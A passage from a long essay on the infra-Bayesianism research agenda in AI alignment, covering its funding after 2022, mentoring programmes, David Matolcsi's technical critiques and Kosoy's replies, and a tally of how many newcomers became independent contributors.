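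The agenda still had some funding after FTX collapsed. A donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them wins the right to direct all of it, replaced the lost grant. A US-based project took charge of that money and hired Gergely Szucs in 2023. Late that year, Kosoy said that one of her scholars from winter 2022 had a long-term position working on the agenda. Szucs is the most likely candidate. If so, he went from a mentored project to a salaried job.

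ALTER also won $339,900 in 2023, including $316,900 for learning theory and mathematical alignment. In May 2024, ALTER reported that its American sister project had hired Alexander Appel as well. The hire was valuable for the theory, but it kept a founder employed rather than adding a newcomer. In the same update, ALTER noted that MIRI, which had supported Kosoy's research for years, was moving away from mathematical AI safety.

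Some support came from outside Kosoy's circle. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent large-scale suffering, gave Paul Rapoport a grant for the independent research he wrote up as "Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes". The 2022 advertisement listed the behaviour of learning agents in population games as one of its ten problems, so at least one person got funding to work on such a question without a post at ALTER.

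The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), Kosoy's current group, has been spending more than any of these grants would cover. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy put the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. The money came from the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She asked for enough to employ a third researcher for about a year, but the appeal closed without raising anything.

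At that point the team consisted of Kosoy and Appel, who had founded the theory. Neither of the two newcomers who had held research posts was listed as a member. When Kosoy listed the ways the hire might fail, she put not finding a suitable researcher first and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough second. She evidently did not think that money would solve the whole problem. Unlike the 2022 advertisement, her plan this time included training the new researcher.

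One of CORAL's five funding sources has since ended. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for a £59 million programme on mathematically verified AI, lists Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", as closed. ARIA also marks several other projects in the same group as closed, so the closure is little evidence of what ARIA thinks of her work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes recommendations for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. In its 2025 round, it recommended $140,000 for CORAL, including $50,000 awarded in advance. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the round's total as $34.33 million, so CORAL received about 0.4% of it. The $140,000 would cover roughly four months at CORAL's earlier rate of spending. John Wentworth, who had offered the bounty for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism and whose work is also largely theoretical, received $258,000. The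 evaluators were therefore willing to pay for small theoretical projects, but they did not recommend enough for CORAL to expand.

### What ran in 2025 and 2026

General fellowships did much better with the same funder. In its 2025 round, it recommended $289,000 for MATS and $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, although all but $20,000 of the PIBBSS money was a pledge to match other donations. A fellowship with many mentors is less risky to fund than a programme devoted to one person's agenda, since some of its projects will probably succeed even if others fail. If Kosoy joins such a fellowship, somebody else raises the money for stipends and arranges the housing.

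She did so in 2026 as a mentor in the PIBBSS summer fellowship, which ran from June to September in London. PrincInt, which runs the fellowship, offered $4,000 a month and help with housing. Kosoy's requirements and example projects were almost the same as those for the cancelled programme. She said exceptional fellows might get a further paid research fellowship at CORAL, depending on its funding. She has not published how many fellows she took or what they produced.

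PIBBSS is a somewhat odd match for Kosoy's stream because it was set up to bring in researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, whereas she needs people who can prove theorems. She also has no control over the fellowship's admission criteria. A mathematician who would suit her may never look at an advertisement aimed at biologists and political theorists, so she probably still has to find most of her own applicants.

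PrincInt's *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* announced another round, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. The round is also open to people from linguistics, media studies and the humanities. Nothing public indicates that Kosoy is mentoring in it.

MATS has meanwhile become much larger. Its summer 2026 programme was to have 100 mentors and 120 fellows, nearly twice as many fellows as in the winter when Kosoy last had a known stream there. MATS describes an agent foundations stream under Demski, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, but apparently none under Kosoy. The lack of a Kosoy stream matters because MATS fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research after the first 10 to 12 weeks, which her own programme could not offer. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied got it. A newcomer on that schedule could spend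 the first summer learning infra-Bayesianism and still have time to work on a question of their own.

AI systems could in principle relieve the shortage of mentors. They can now prove difficult theorems, and a typical project in Kosoy's stream consists of filling in definitions and proving basic results. They might also answer questions a beginner would otherwise save for the weekly call. However, there seems to be no public account of anyone using AI to learn or extend infra-Bayesianism. Somebody would still have to decide whether a new definition captures the right idea. If AI helped newcomers produce drafts faster, Kosoy could also have more to check.

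Selecting applicants has already become harder. MATS forbids applicants to use language models in any part of an application unless a particular test allows it, and may disqualify those who do. Kosoy has relied on take-home mathematics problems, which let one busy mentor compare many strangers quickly. She learns less from these problems when an applicant could have used a language model to solve them, so she may need interviews or supervised tests, which would take more of her time.

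A mentor's place in a general fellowship also depends on other people's opinion of the agenda. When MATS chose its mentors for winter 2023–24, its staff considered how much they expected each agenda to reduce catastrophic risk and what experts they trusted thought of it. They chose Kosoy that time. But a mentor whose work few outsiders can evaluate depends heavily on the opinions of those few, and some of them have studied infra-Bayesianism closely and were not convinced.

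## The view that people who understood the theory doubted its worth

David Matolcsi has written the fullest account of studying infra-Bayesianism and deciding against it. He was a pure mathematician who joined Kosoy's stream at MATS because her agenda was the closest to what he already knew. After about three and a half months of reading and asking her questions, he published a long and mostly critical review in February 2023. Two months later he wrote *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, which won most of Wentworth's bounty, so he clearly understood the basic ideas. But Kosoy had told him that only three people in the world fully understood the 2020 sequence, and he did not think he had come close.

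Matolcsi came to distrust his own reason for choosing the stream. He compared himself to a man with only a hammer, desperate to find nails. He had met other pure mathematicians who took up the theory because it was the most mathematical approach to alignment. He advised newcomers to work on the underlying questions in their own way first, and he regretted not spending at least a few weeks doing so himself. Kosoy's entry test selects for people who can prove theorems, so her stream probably attracts some mathematicians who haven't yet decided whether they believe in the agenda.

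### Ideal agents and real AI systems

Kosoy studies idealised agents in the hope that powerful AI systems will behave roughly like them. Matolcsi illustrates this hope with chess. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero by inspecting its neural network, but its play approximates minimax, the ideal procedure of searching every line of play to the end. Minimax provably never loses to scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate, so AlphaZero probably won't either.

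Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to any ideal for this to work. Napoleon pursued his goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped a British general predict his movements. He expected advanced AI to be a similar muddle of heuristics, only more alien.

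Kosoy is more hopeful about theory. She has written that a pretty good theory of deep learning will more likely than not exist within a decade, and she thinks there must be a mathematical reason why such simple algorithms do well in so many domains. Her reply gives a reason to keep working on the theory, but it doesn't remove Matolcsi's doubt. A good theory of deep learning could still show that real systems are nothing like the ideal agent, as he expected.

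### How much the theory had delivered

Because the founders' posts contained long formulas, Matolcsi had assumed that the posts solved much of the problem. He found definitions and conjectures, but very few useful properties that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI, the idealised Bayesian agent. He thought this was impressive for two people working for a few years. But a new researcher had little to rely on except Kosoy's hunch, and Matolcsi believed she would agree that strong evidence was still missing.

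Kosoy objected that her work on physicalism did contain theorems. Matolcsi replied by distinguishing internal results from external ones. Complex analysis has many beautiful theorems about its own objects, but it became important partly because it helped prove the prime number theorem, which people already cared about. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external by this standard and most of the rest as internal.

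Kosoy answered that the line depends on the original problem. If the problem is to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, infra-Bayesian hypotheses are part of the answer and not just a tool for reaching it. A regret bound for slot machines is a toy result, but a strong enough bound would be evidence that any algorithm satisfying it was close to general intelligence. She is right that the distinction is blurry. But nobody had proved such a bound, so a newcomer deciding what to study in 2023 could not count it in the theory's favour.

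### Why plan for the worst case?

Rohin Shah, who had summarised the theory for his newsletter, saw no reason an agent must plan for the worst case. He suspected that planning for the best case would give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match. Kosoy agreed that this works for Newcomb's problem. If wrong predictions bring an enormous penalty instead of an enormous reward, a best-case agent ignores the possibility of a wrong prediction and takes only the opaque box, as the worst-case agent does.

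But Kosoy argued that only worst-case planning gives a guarantee. Let C be a hypothesis, understood as a set of environments, and let U(π, e) be the expected payoff of policy π in environment e. The value of C is the best worst case that any policy can achieve:

V(C) = max over π of (min over e in C of U(π, e)).

If the agent has low regret against C, its own worst case over C is at least V(C) − ε, where ε shrinks to zero as the agent comes to care more about the distant future. Now suppose the true environment e* belongs to C. Then

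U(π, e*) ≥ min over e in C of U(π, e) ≥ V(C) − ε.

The first step holds because a minimum is never greater than any of the values it is taken over. The second holds by the definition of low regret. The agent gets its guarantee without learning which environment in C is the true one.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum reverses the first inequality, so the agent has a ceiling on its payoff instead of a floor. Suppose one arm of a slot machine always pays 0.4, and the other's expected payoff can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and can change with every pull. A worst-case agent pulls the first arm and gets 0.4, while a best-case agent pulls the second. The best-case agent may average 0.1 and still never switch, because its hypothesis always allows an expected payoff of 0.9 on the next pull.

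The argument assumes that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true of the environment, which is much weaker than realizability but can still fail. It also assumes that the hypotheses are learnable together, which rules out many traps. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it gives no estimate of how long learning takes. It can also be worthless. For example, the set of all environments certainly contains the true one, but no policy can guarantee much against it.

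A cautious agent could also minimise its largest possible regret instead of using maximin. For a single pull in the example, the largest regret is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for the first arm and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the second, so the agent would pick the second if it had to commit to one arm. Kosoy pointed out that this rule reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the agent's payoffs. The offset b from infradistributions can provide that dependence here. Let b be 1 minus the best payoff available, which is 0.1 if the second arm pays 0.9 and 0.6 if it pays 0.1. With b added, the first arm's worst score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the second's is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so maximin also picks the second arm. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can express virtually any guarantee one might want.

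Shah accepted the point about guarantees but had another worry. If some bits come from another agent and one slightly suspects that they favour 1, a cautious person might bet a little on 1, while an agent with Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them. Appel answered that the agent would also have hypotheses under which the bits are partly predictable, so it would bet now and then and stop if it kept losing. Shah thought this made sense and said that perhaps he hadn't really internalised the part about learning. Kosoy and Appel made the stronger case, provided that one wants guarantees.

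### What low regret still permits

Matolcsi asked how foolishly an agent could behave and still satisfy the guarantee. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which he published on the same day as his review, an agent plays X or Y in each round and then observes a 0 or a 1. Playing Y adds 1 more to the agent's loss than playing X, and observing a 1 adds 10. The agent's choices don't affect the observations, so it should always play X.

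Suppose the agent has a flaw that makes it play Y as long as the observations match the sequence in Matolcsi's explainer, which has a 1 at every square-free position. Low regret rules out this flaw only if Murphy, the imagined adversary, would want to exploit it under one of the laws the agent considers. Matolcsi uses a law that fixes every fourth and every ninth observation at 0 and lets Murphy choose the others. A looser law that fixes only every fourth observation at 0 gives a different result.

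| Law | Average loss if Murphy shows every 1 the law allows | Average loss if Murphy exploits the flaw | Does low regret rule out the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth observation is 0 | 7.50 | 7.08 | No |
| Every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 | 6.67 | 7.08 | Yes |

About 60.8% of positions are square-free, so if Murphy exploits the flaw, the agent loses 6.08 from the observations and 1 from playing Y. Under the looser law, Murphy does more harm by ignoring the flaw, so the flaw adds nothing to the agent's regret. If the agent considers only that law and the world does produce the square-free sequence, the agent can play Y forever.

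Whether the agent acts sensibly therefore depends on how detailed its laws are. Matolcsi suspected that they would need an infeasible amount of detail, much like the Bayesian hypotheses they were meant to replace. Kosoy found it natural to assume that some prior is both rich enough and practical to compute with. She noted that a Solomonoff prior with limited computing power almost works, and that deep learning shows how much simple algorithms can do. Her argument makes such a prior plausible, but she did not have one.

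Matolcsi also told a story about a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, and it expects everything it can't model to go badly. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. The agent values these surprises more than an unburnt hand, so they can't be Murphy's way of tempting it to touch the stove. None of its laws explains them, and its guarantee no longer covers what it does next. It might touch the stove.

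Kosoy replied that an agent that touched the stove would be exploring, and that early chemists must also have looked foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel what it had learned. Kosoy then conceded that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, though she thought a natural learning algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. She proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent's policy stay nearly optimal when a little noise is added to the environment. She soon withdrew it, because two hypotheses can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove.

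This reply addresses the story better than the mathematics. An engineer could probably choose an algorithm that leaves the stove alone, but its safety would not come from the theorem. Matolcsi considered adding laws that limit the average harm from everything else, and found that they don't work either. A limit over any fixed number of rounds fails if good and bad runs keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life makes the hypothesis depend on how long the agent expects to live, and the agent may then need much of that life to test it.

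### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi objected most strongly to infra-Bayesian physicalism. He thought it addressed the most interesting questions in the agenda, and he saw real appeal in its answers. For example, an agent that learns chemistry does not lose its values when "people" turn out to be collections of atoms, because it values computations, which stay the same under the new description. But he called physicalism a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a program not run.

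Matolcsi argues in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) that the problem has a more basic source than physicalism. Suppose the badness of N identical copies of someone's suffering grows more slowly than N, for example as √N. An agent that assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed will suppose that a vast number of copies already exist, perhaps inside quarks. If there are a trillion, one more adds about 1/(2√N), or one two-millionth, of the badness of the first. The agent assumes no hidden copies of good events and counts those in full, so it would torture someone for a hundred years to give a child an ice cream.

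Kosoy replied that the conclusion also depends on Knightian uncertainty about whether anything is being simulated anywhere, which ordinary infra-Bayesianism doesn't require. If the agent gave even 1% probability to a hypothesis with no hidden copies, the torture would count for at least 1% of its full badness, 20,000 times as much as before. So her reply succeeds for the basic theory, but the problem remains in physicalism, which does assume this uncertainty. Kosoy conjectured that the assumption matters for learning but did not know whether it was necessary.

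She had also suggested that such an agent would cause little suffering in practice, since in a finite universe it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi still worried that the agent might enslave everyone on Earth to reach distant galaxies slightly sooner. Kosoy stressed that she was proposing only to investigate these assumptions, not to build a powerful AI on them. About a year after introducing physicalism, she wrote that every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange. LessWrong's topic page lists a post by Marcus Ogren from April 2025 called "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism", so work on the problem was continuing two years after the review.

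### Kosoy's case for the theory

When asked why an agent shouldn't just plan for the average case, Kosoy answered that it has no justified prior to average over. People often justify the Solomonoff prior by saying that the universe is simple. But nobody can compute that prior, so a simple universe can't contain an agent that uses it. A real agent would need a version limited to hypotheses that are easy to compute, which makes sense only if the whole universe is easy to compute, and it isn't. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties worth exploiting.

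Matolcsi cites a theorem that shows why the limit on computing matters so much. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a Solomonoff learner with unlimited computing eventually predicts the even bits of a sequence if they are always 0, whatever the odd bits are. The founders' favourite example is therefore not a problem for every Bayesian. When Matolcsi wrote, it was an open question whether the learner also succeeds if the even bits are random and are 0 only 80% of the time.

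Matolcsi and Kosoy agreed that the theory does well on Newcomb's problem, but a commenter under his review objected that the founders rule out wrong predictions by hand, so the good result only reflects what they assumed. Kosoy replied that the interesting question is what an agent can learn. When Newcomb-like games repeat, an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward, while an infra-Bayesian one provably reaches it, as long as the predictor's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that can never arise. She thought it was unreasonable to demand success without that condition, because an agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to drop the hypothesis. The commenter conceded that standard decision theories ignore learning, but still wanted agents that solve the harder cases.

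### Judging the theory before learning it

That commenter decided not to study infra-Bayesianism in depth because the philosophical disagreement with Kosoy seemed too great. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it left many of Kosoy's technical points unanswered. The mathematician who told Demski about giving up on the write-ups had the same difficulty. A newcomer can't judge the theory without learning what its guarantees assume and how strong they are, which takes a large part of the 200 hours needed to learn the theory.

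In most subjects, a student can avoid this circle by looking at applications or asking experts who have no stake in the answer. Infra-Bayesianism had few applications, and most of the people who understood it well had helped create it. One LessWrong user asked a founding member of the alignment field for an opinion, reasoning that very few people could evaluate Kosoy's claims directly. The mathematician suggested that good pay might attract people who were undecided. Pay would compensate them for a wasted year but wouldn't help them predict whether they would waste it.

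Outsiders can also think too highly of the theory. Some young researchers asked Matolcsi whether it was feasible to combine several competing scientific theories into one infra-Bayesian model, and he took this as a sign that people believed in results that didn't exist. His review gave newcomers a way to judge the theory without first learning all of it. The review has 109 points on LessWrong, compared with 66 for his explainer, so more people may have seen his case against learning the theory than his introduction to it.

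The circle also makes it hard to count the doubters, because people who give up early can't say much about the theory, and those who finish and then leave have little reason to write about it. Matolcsi is the only one who has published a detailed account of learning the theory from Kosoy and then advising others to look elsewhere. His case shows that a capable person may choose not to work on the theory because they doubt its worth, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

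### Assessments since 2025

Matolcsi hoped someone would report after a year or two on whether the theory had produced more results, but nobody seems to have published such a report. Some of his complaints are now out of date. In *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extended the most general known theory of regret bounds, by Foster and colleagues, to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though with slightly looser bounds. This connects infra-Bayesianism to questions that researchers outside alignment already study, which gives mathematicians another reason to look at it, though Matolcsi might still call the result internal.

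Outside assessments are few and brief. "Against Infrabayesianism" appeared on LessWrong in July 2025, and readers voted it down to −15 points. A more sympathetic blog post from November 2025, *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles*, argues very tentatively that infra-Bayesian agents should do well on problems like Newcomb's. The blogger had asked leading researchers in the theory how to build such an agent, and found them "bizarrely uninterested" in anything except proofs of regret bounds.

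Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent in 2026, but it beat a Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong. A sceptic like Matolcsi would want to know how often a powerful AI would have a prior that wrong, which can't be learned from a test with two slot-machine arms.

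## How many people became independent contributors

Since 2020, one newcomer has clearly become an independent contributor to infra-Bayesianism, and five have by a generous count. An independent contributor here is someone other than Kosoy and Appel who has published a new result in the theory, on a question they chose or led, outside a mentored project. Many more people have published work about the theory, but most wrote explainers or worked on a mentor's question.

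| What a person has published | People | Without the 14 who share one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Anything about the theory | At least 37 | At least 23 |
| A new result | 22 | 8 |
| A new result as an independent contributor, on a generous reading | 5 | 5 |
| A new result as an independent contributor, on a strict reading | 1 | 1 |

### Who has published what

LessWrong's topic page for infra-Bayesianism lists nearly 70 posts, the latest from December 2025. Apart from the founders, 22 people have explained the theory there, criticised it, borrowed from it or added to it. That figure leaves out interviewers, people who mainly asked for explanations, and the writer of a memoir about the early history of rationalism. Papers from 2024 to 2026 add another 15. The true total is somewhat higher, because the page doesn't say who wrote the joint posts and some relevant work lacks the tag.

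Newcomers were slow to appear as authors of formal papers. Kosoy wrote *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) alone and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) with Appel. Both 2026 papers have newcomers among their authors. Aryal and colleagues, who built the small working agent, are 14 participants in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and their mentor, Paul Rapoport. Vinayak Pathak wrote *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* with Kosoy.

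The table covers everyone with a new result, along with three people who learned the theory early and taught it to others. A dash means the public record shows nothing. That is weak evidence that a person stopped, because few people announce it when they move to another subject.

| Person | Way in | First output | New result | Who set the question | Later work or current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
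| Thomas Larsen | Reading | Explainer, May 2022 | None | – | Helped with the exercises; co-wrote the forecast "AI 2027" in 2025 |
| Jack Parker and Connall Garrod | Summer fellowship under Appel | Exercises, September 2022 | None | Appel | Video series, September 2022 |
| Viktoria Malyasova | Reading, then testing the exercises | Post on a theorem, April 2022 | Population games, March 2023 | Probably Kosoy | – |
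| David Matolcsi | MATS, under Kosoy | Review and technical critique, February 2023 | Critical results, 2023 | Partly himself | Explainer and a further critique, April 2023 |
| Gergely Szucs | MATS, under Kosoy | Post on quantum logic, February 2023 | Quantum mechanics and physicalism, February 2024 | Apparently Kosoy | Research post from 2023; current job unknown |
| Paul Rapoport | Reading | Explainer, August 2023 | Working agent, May 2026 | Himself | Research manager at MATS |
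| Hanna Gabor | MATS, under Kosoy | Post on haggling, May 2024 | The same post | Kosoy | – |
| Marcus Ogren | Marriage to Kosoy | Post on physicalism, April 2025 | The same post | Kosoy | – |
| Cole Wyeth | His own research on AIXI | Post on imprecise probability, April 2025 | In a neighbouring theory | Himself | Further AIXI paper, December 2025 |
| Brittany Gelb | Doctoral study, then commissioned work | Explainer, May 2025 | Newcomb-like problems, December 2025 | Probably Kosoy or MIRI | – |
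| 14 SPAR participants | Mentoring under Rapoport | Working agent, May 2026 | The same paper | Rapoport | Nearly all gave a university affiliation |
| Vinayak Pathak | Earlier career in learning theory | Paper with Kosoy, October 2026 | The same paper | Kosoy raised it in 2024 | Researcher at CORAL |

The remaining 11 people wrote explainers, comments or comparisons. Pablo Villalobos, Cleo Nardo and a user called samshap each related the theory to another framework, and part of that work might count as a new result by a lenient standard. None of the three has more than one post on the topic page.

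Counting Wyeth would raise the number of people with a new result from 22 to 23. His first post connects imprecise probability to the semimeasures used in AIXI, which resemble probability distributions but may add up to less than one. This is close to the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism, but he reached it through the theory of AIXI and was mainly trying to improve that theory.

### What the results show

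Two of the results concern physicalism. Szucs applied it to quantum mechanics, which required him to work out which programs a quantum universe runs. His post is also the main source of worked examples of physicalism.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) then removed the monotonicity principle, which had led Matolcsi to call physicalism a failed framework. In his version, suppose the universe has only one possible physical history, and the only program of interest outputs either 1 or 2. The program is running if the history is compatible with just one of those outputs, because the physical world then depends on what the program outputs, and it is not running if the history is compatible with both.

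Under the original bridge transform, an agent that knows nothing about how the program and the history are related must assume that any program it dislikes is running. Ogren's version keeps the possibilities in which as little as possible is running, so the agent concludes that the program is not running and can prefer things to stay that way.

Ogren describes a drawback of this in a footnote. If the agent becomes certain that the program's output is 1, the new version implies that the program is running, on the principle that nobody can be sure of an output unless something computes it. So by learning more, the agent gains a possibility it had excluded, which can't happen under the original transform. Ogren also points out that several of Szucs's proofs rely on monotonicity, so somebody would have to redo them. Physicalism still has no theory of learning, and therefore no regret bounds,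 which Ogren considers its biggest remaining gap.

In the last part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb formalizes repeated versions of three problems involving predictors: Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay. An agent that treats paying as good news about the termites will pay, although its payment can't affect them. Gelb shows that infra-Bayesian agents choose the best policy in examples where standard decision theories fail. She ends with a theorem for predictors whose behaviour does not depend on what the agent would do in situations that can never arise. Kosoy had mentioned that condition in 2023, so Gelb's contribution is mostly the careful public treatment.

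Rapoport's group ran Newcomb's problem as a simulation, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, an agent that always takes only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average. An agent that always takes both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, because the opaque box is full only when the predictor is wrong. The two averages are equal at α = 0.55, and at α = 0.9 they are $9 for one box and $2 for both. The infra-Bayesian agent followed the best policy, taking one box when accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below.

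That test involved no learning, since the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The group's more useful contribution may be a way to make the theory fit in a computer. An infradistribution generally contains infinitely many pairs (λμ, b), but only its corners are needed to compute the worst case. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the program can store a short list of corners and update each one. As a check, the group gave the agent a single pair, and its results on four slot-machine problems exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

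The program handles only finite sets of outcomes and problems with no changing state. Aryal and colleagues also report that their regret bounds grow in proportion to time, so the bounds don't guarantee that the agent's average loss per round shrinks. The founders proved that guarantee for some problems, and it is supposed to make the theory valuable, but the first working agent does not yet demonstrate it.

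Kosoy showed in 2024 that low regret is possible in certain slot-machine problems with credal sets, but her proof did not show that a computer could find the right choices in a reasonable time. Pathak and Kosoy identify a special case where it can. In that case, an unknown linear rule connects the arm the learner pulls to the average outcome, and an adversary chooses any features of the outcome that the rule may leave open.

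In their simpler algorithm, the learner starts with a narrow guess about which average outcomes the rule permits. It chooses the arm with the best worst case under that guess and pulls it n times in a row. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess to include it. A narrow guess makes every arm look at least roughly as good as it is, so the learner tries promising arms and finds out when its guess was wrong.

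Longer blocks give more accurate averages, but they also make each mistake more expensive. The learner widens its guess only about log n times, so those blocks cost roughly n rounds in total if one ignores logarithms. In the other blocks, its error is about 1/√n per round. Total regret over T rounds is then about

n + T/√n,

which is smallest, up to a constant, when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 and a regret of about 20,000, or 0.02 per round, leaving out constant factors. Pathak and Kosoy's full algorithm brings total regret down to about √T, which is 1,000 on the same rough scale. No algorithm can do much better. They also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast algorithm for them and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

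The hardness results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to run infra-Bayesian agents on rich problems, but the paper is a good example of what a trained outsider can contribute. It uses standard ideas from learning theory, so a researcher in that field could judge it without reading the 2020 sequence.

The other new results are smaller in scale. Malyasova studied fixed points (states that persist once a system reaches them) in games among a population whose members die. Gabor set out how infra-Bayesian agents with different goals might bargain with each other. Matolcsi produced negative results, showing how foolishly an agent can act while still having low regret and tracing the monotonicity problem to the basic theory.

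### The one clear case

Rapoport, who posts as Lorxus, wrote "Untangling Infrabayesianism", the 28-page explainer from August 2023. According to his MATS staff profile, he has a doctorate and a journal publication in geometric group theory, a branch of pure mathematics. He switched to full-time AI safety work in 2023, which the profile jokingly attributes to years of reading LessWrong.

Rapoport's first attempts to get paid for work on the theory failed. In *Grant for Research into Infrabayesian Physicalism (GRIP)*, an undated appeal on Manifund, he asked for living expenses while he improved his explainer and tried to win ALTER's $50,000 prize. If he raised enough, he and a collaborator would also build a learning agent that could solve puzzles such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He raised nothing. He posted his submission for the prize on 30 September 2023. The judges decided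 that the only entry ALTER received, presumably his, did not merit an award.

Rapoport carried on anyway, with a fellowship at PIBBSS and a place at MATS. He then led a SPAR stream of about 30 people on infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, which produced the 2026 paper. The Manifund appeal describes the ALTER prize as still open, so he must have had the idea for such an agent by autumn 2023, more than two years before the paper came out.

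The definition is based on who chose or led the question, and the appeal is good evidence that Rapoport did, though the 14 participants may have done much of the work. They share first authorship equally, and he appears as their mentor. Neither founder is an author of the paper. Rapoport is also the first newcomer known to have taught the theory to a group of his own, and his stream had many more places than the two to four that Kosoy planned for her cancelled 2025 programme.

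### The borderline cases

Pathak has the best claim to be the second independent contributor. He is the corresponding author of a strong paper, which he wrote as a researcher at CORAL, not as a fellowship project. However, his co-author, Kosoy, is one of the founders, and the question was originally hers. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, she listed efficient algorithms among the problems that seemed important to solve next. Neither author has said publicly who led the work. I would hesitate to count him until he publishes on a question of his own.

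Counting Szucs would make three. He was the sole author of his post on quantum mechanics and wrote it in a paid job, but he worked within Kosoy's framework, apparently on a question she had suggested. The title of his February 2023 post refers to a SERI MATS research sprint, which supports the earlier guess that he was the MATS scholar Kosoy described as having a long-term position. If so, he went further than anyone else known to have started in her stream.

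Matolcsi would be the fourth, if criticism counts. He chose to ask how badly an agent with low regret could behave, and Kosoy made a concession in response to his answer. In most branches of mathematics, a good counterexample counts as a contribution. But he began the work while studying under Kosoy and published it to explain why he doubted the theory, so he is an unusual example of successful recruitment.

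Wyeth is the fifth and weakest case. He clearly chose his own questions, but whether his results belong to infra-Bayesianism depends on how broadly one defines the field.

Ogren and Gelb do not qualify as independent contributors even under the generous count. Ogren's post contains the most important conceptual change that any newcomer has published, but he thanks Kosoy for "coming up with all of the math" and says the post builds on her notes. His write-up and explanation are valuable, but the ideas came from her. Gelb's sequence began as a commission. She may well have chosen some of the examples and found some of the proofs herself, but nothing she has published shows her leading research on a separate question.

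### Ways in and mentored places

The next table groups the same people by how they came to the theory and adds the number of places where somebody has published it.

| Way in | Known places | People with a new result | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, without a mentor at first | No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exercises, in the 2022 summer fellowship under Appel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
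| Kosoy's MATS streams | Unpublished; at least 5 finished projects | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| ALTER's research job of 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPAR under Rapoport | About 30 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Commissioned work or a personal connection | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier research in a related field | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | – | **22** | **1** | **5** |

The four people in the MATS row are Matolcsi, Szucs, Gabor and Malyasova. Malyasova's inclusion is inferred from the date of the population games post and from its subject, which was on the list of open problems that ALTER published for Kosoy in 2022. Malyasova is the best example of someone who started with practice. In April 2022, before the exercises came out, Malyasova explained Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on how agents' predictions converge, then became the most active outside tester of the exercises and had a new result by the following March.

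Mentoring has been fairly good at producing a first result. At least four people from Kosoy's streams published one, although we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many took part. Most of them have no visible second project, and only Szucs is known to have published again on the theory after starting a job in it. Kosoy designed her projects as write-ups of existing ideas, so it isn't surprising that they rarely turned people into independent researchers within a few months.

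Rapoport's participants have not had time to show whether they will become independent contributors. Fourteen of the roughly 30 people in the stream became authors, a high share for a difficult subject, but all 14 worked on the same paper. Several more may have contributed to work that is still in progress. None of the 14 appears under their own name among the authors on LessWrong's topic page. The stream seems to have reached people whom the explainers and advertisements on LessWrong had not, including physicists and students at universities in Argentina, France and Switzerland. If two of them publish on questions of their own, the strict count will rise from one to three.

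### Why people stayed or left

Matolcsi left because he doubted the theory's worth. For the others, there are mostly hints.

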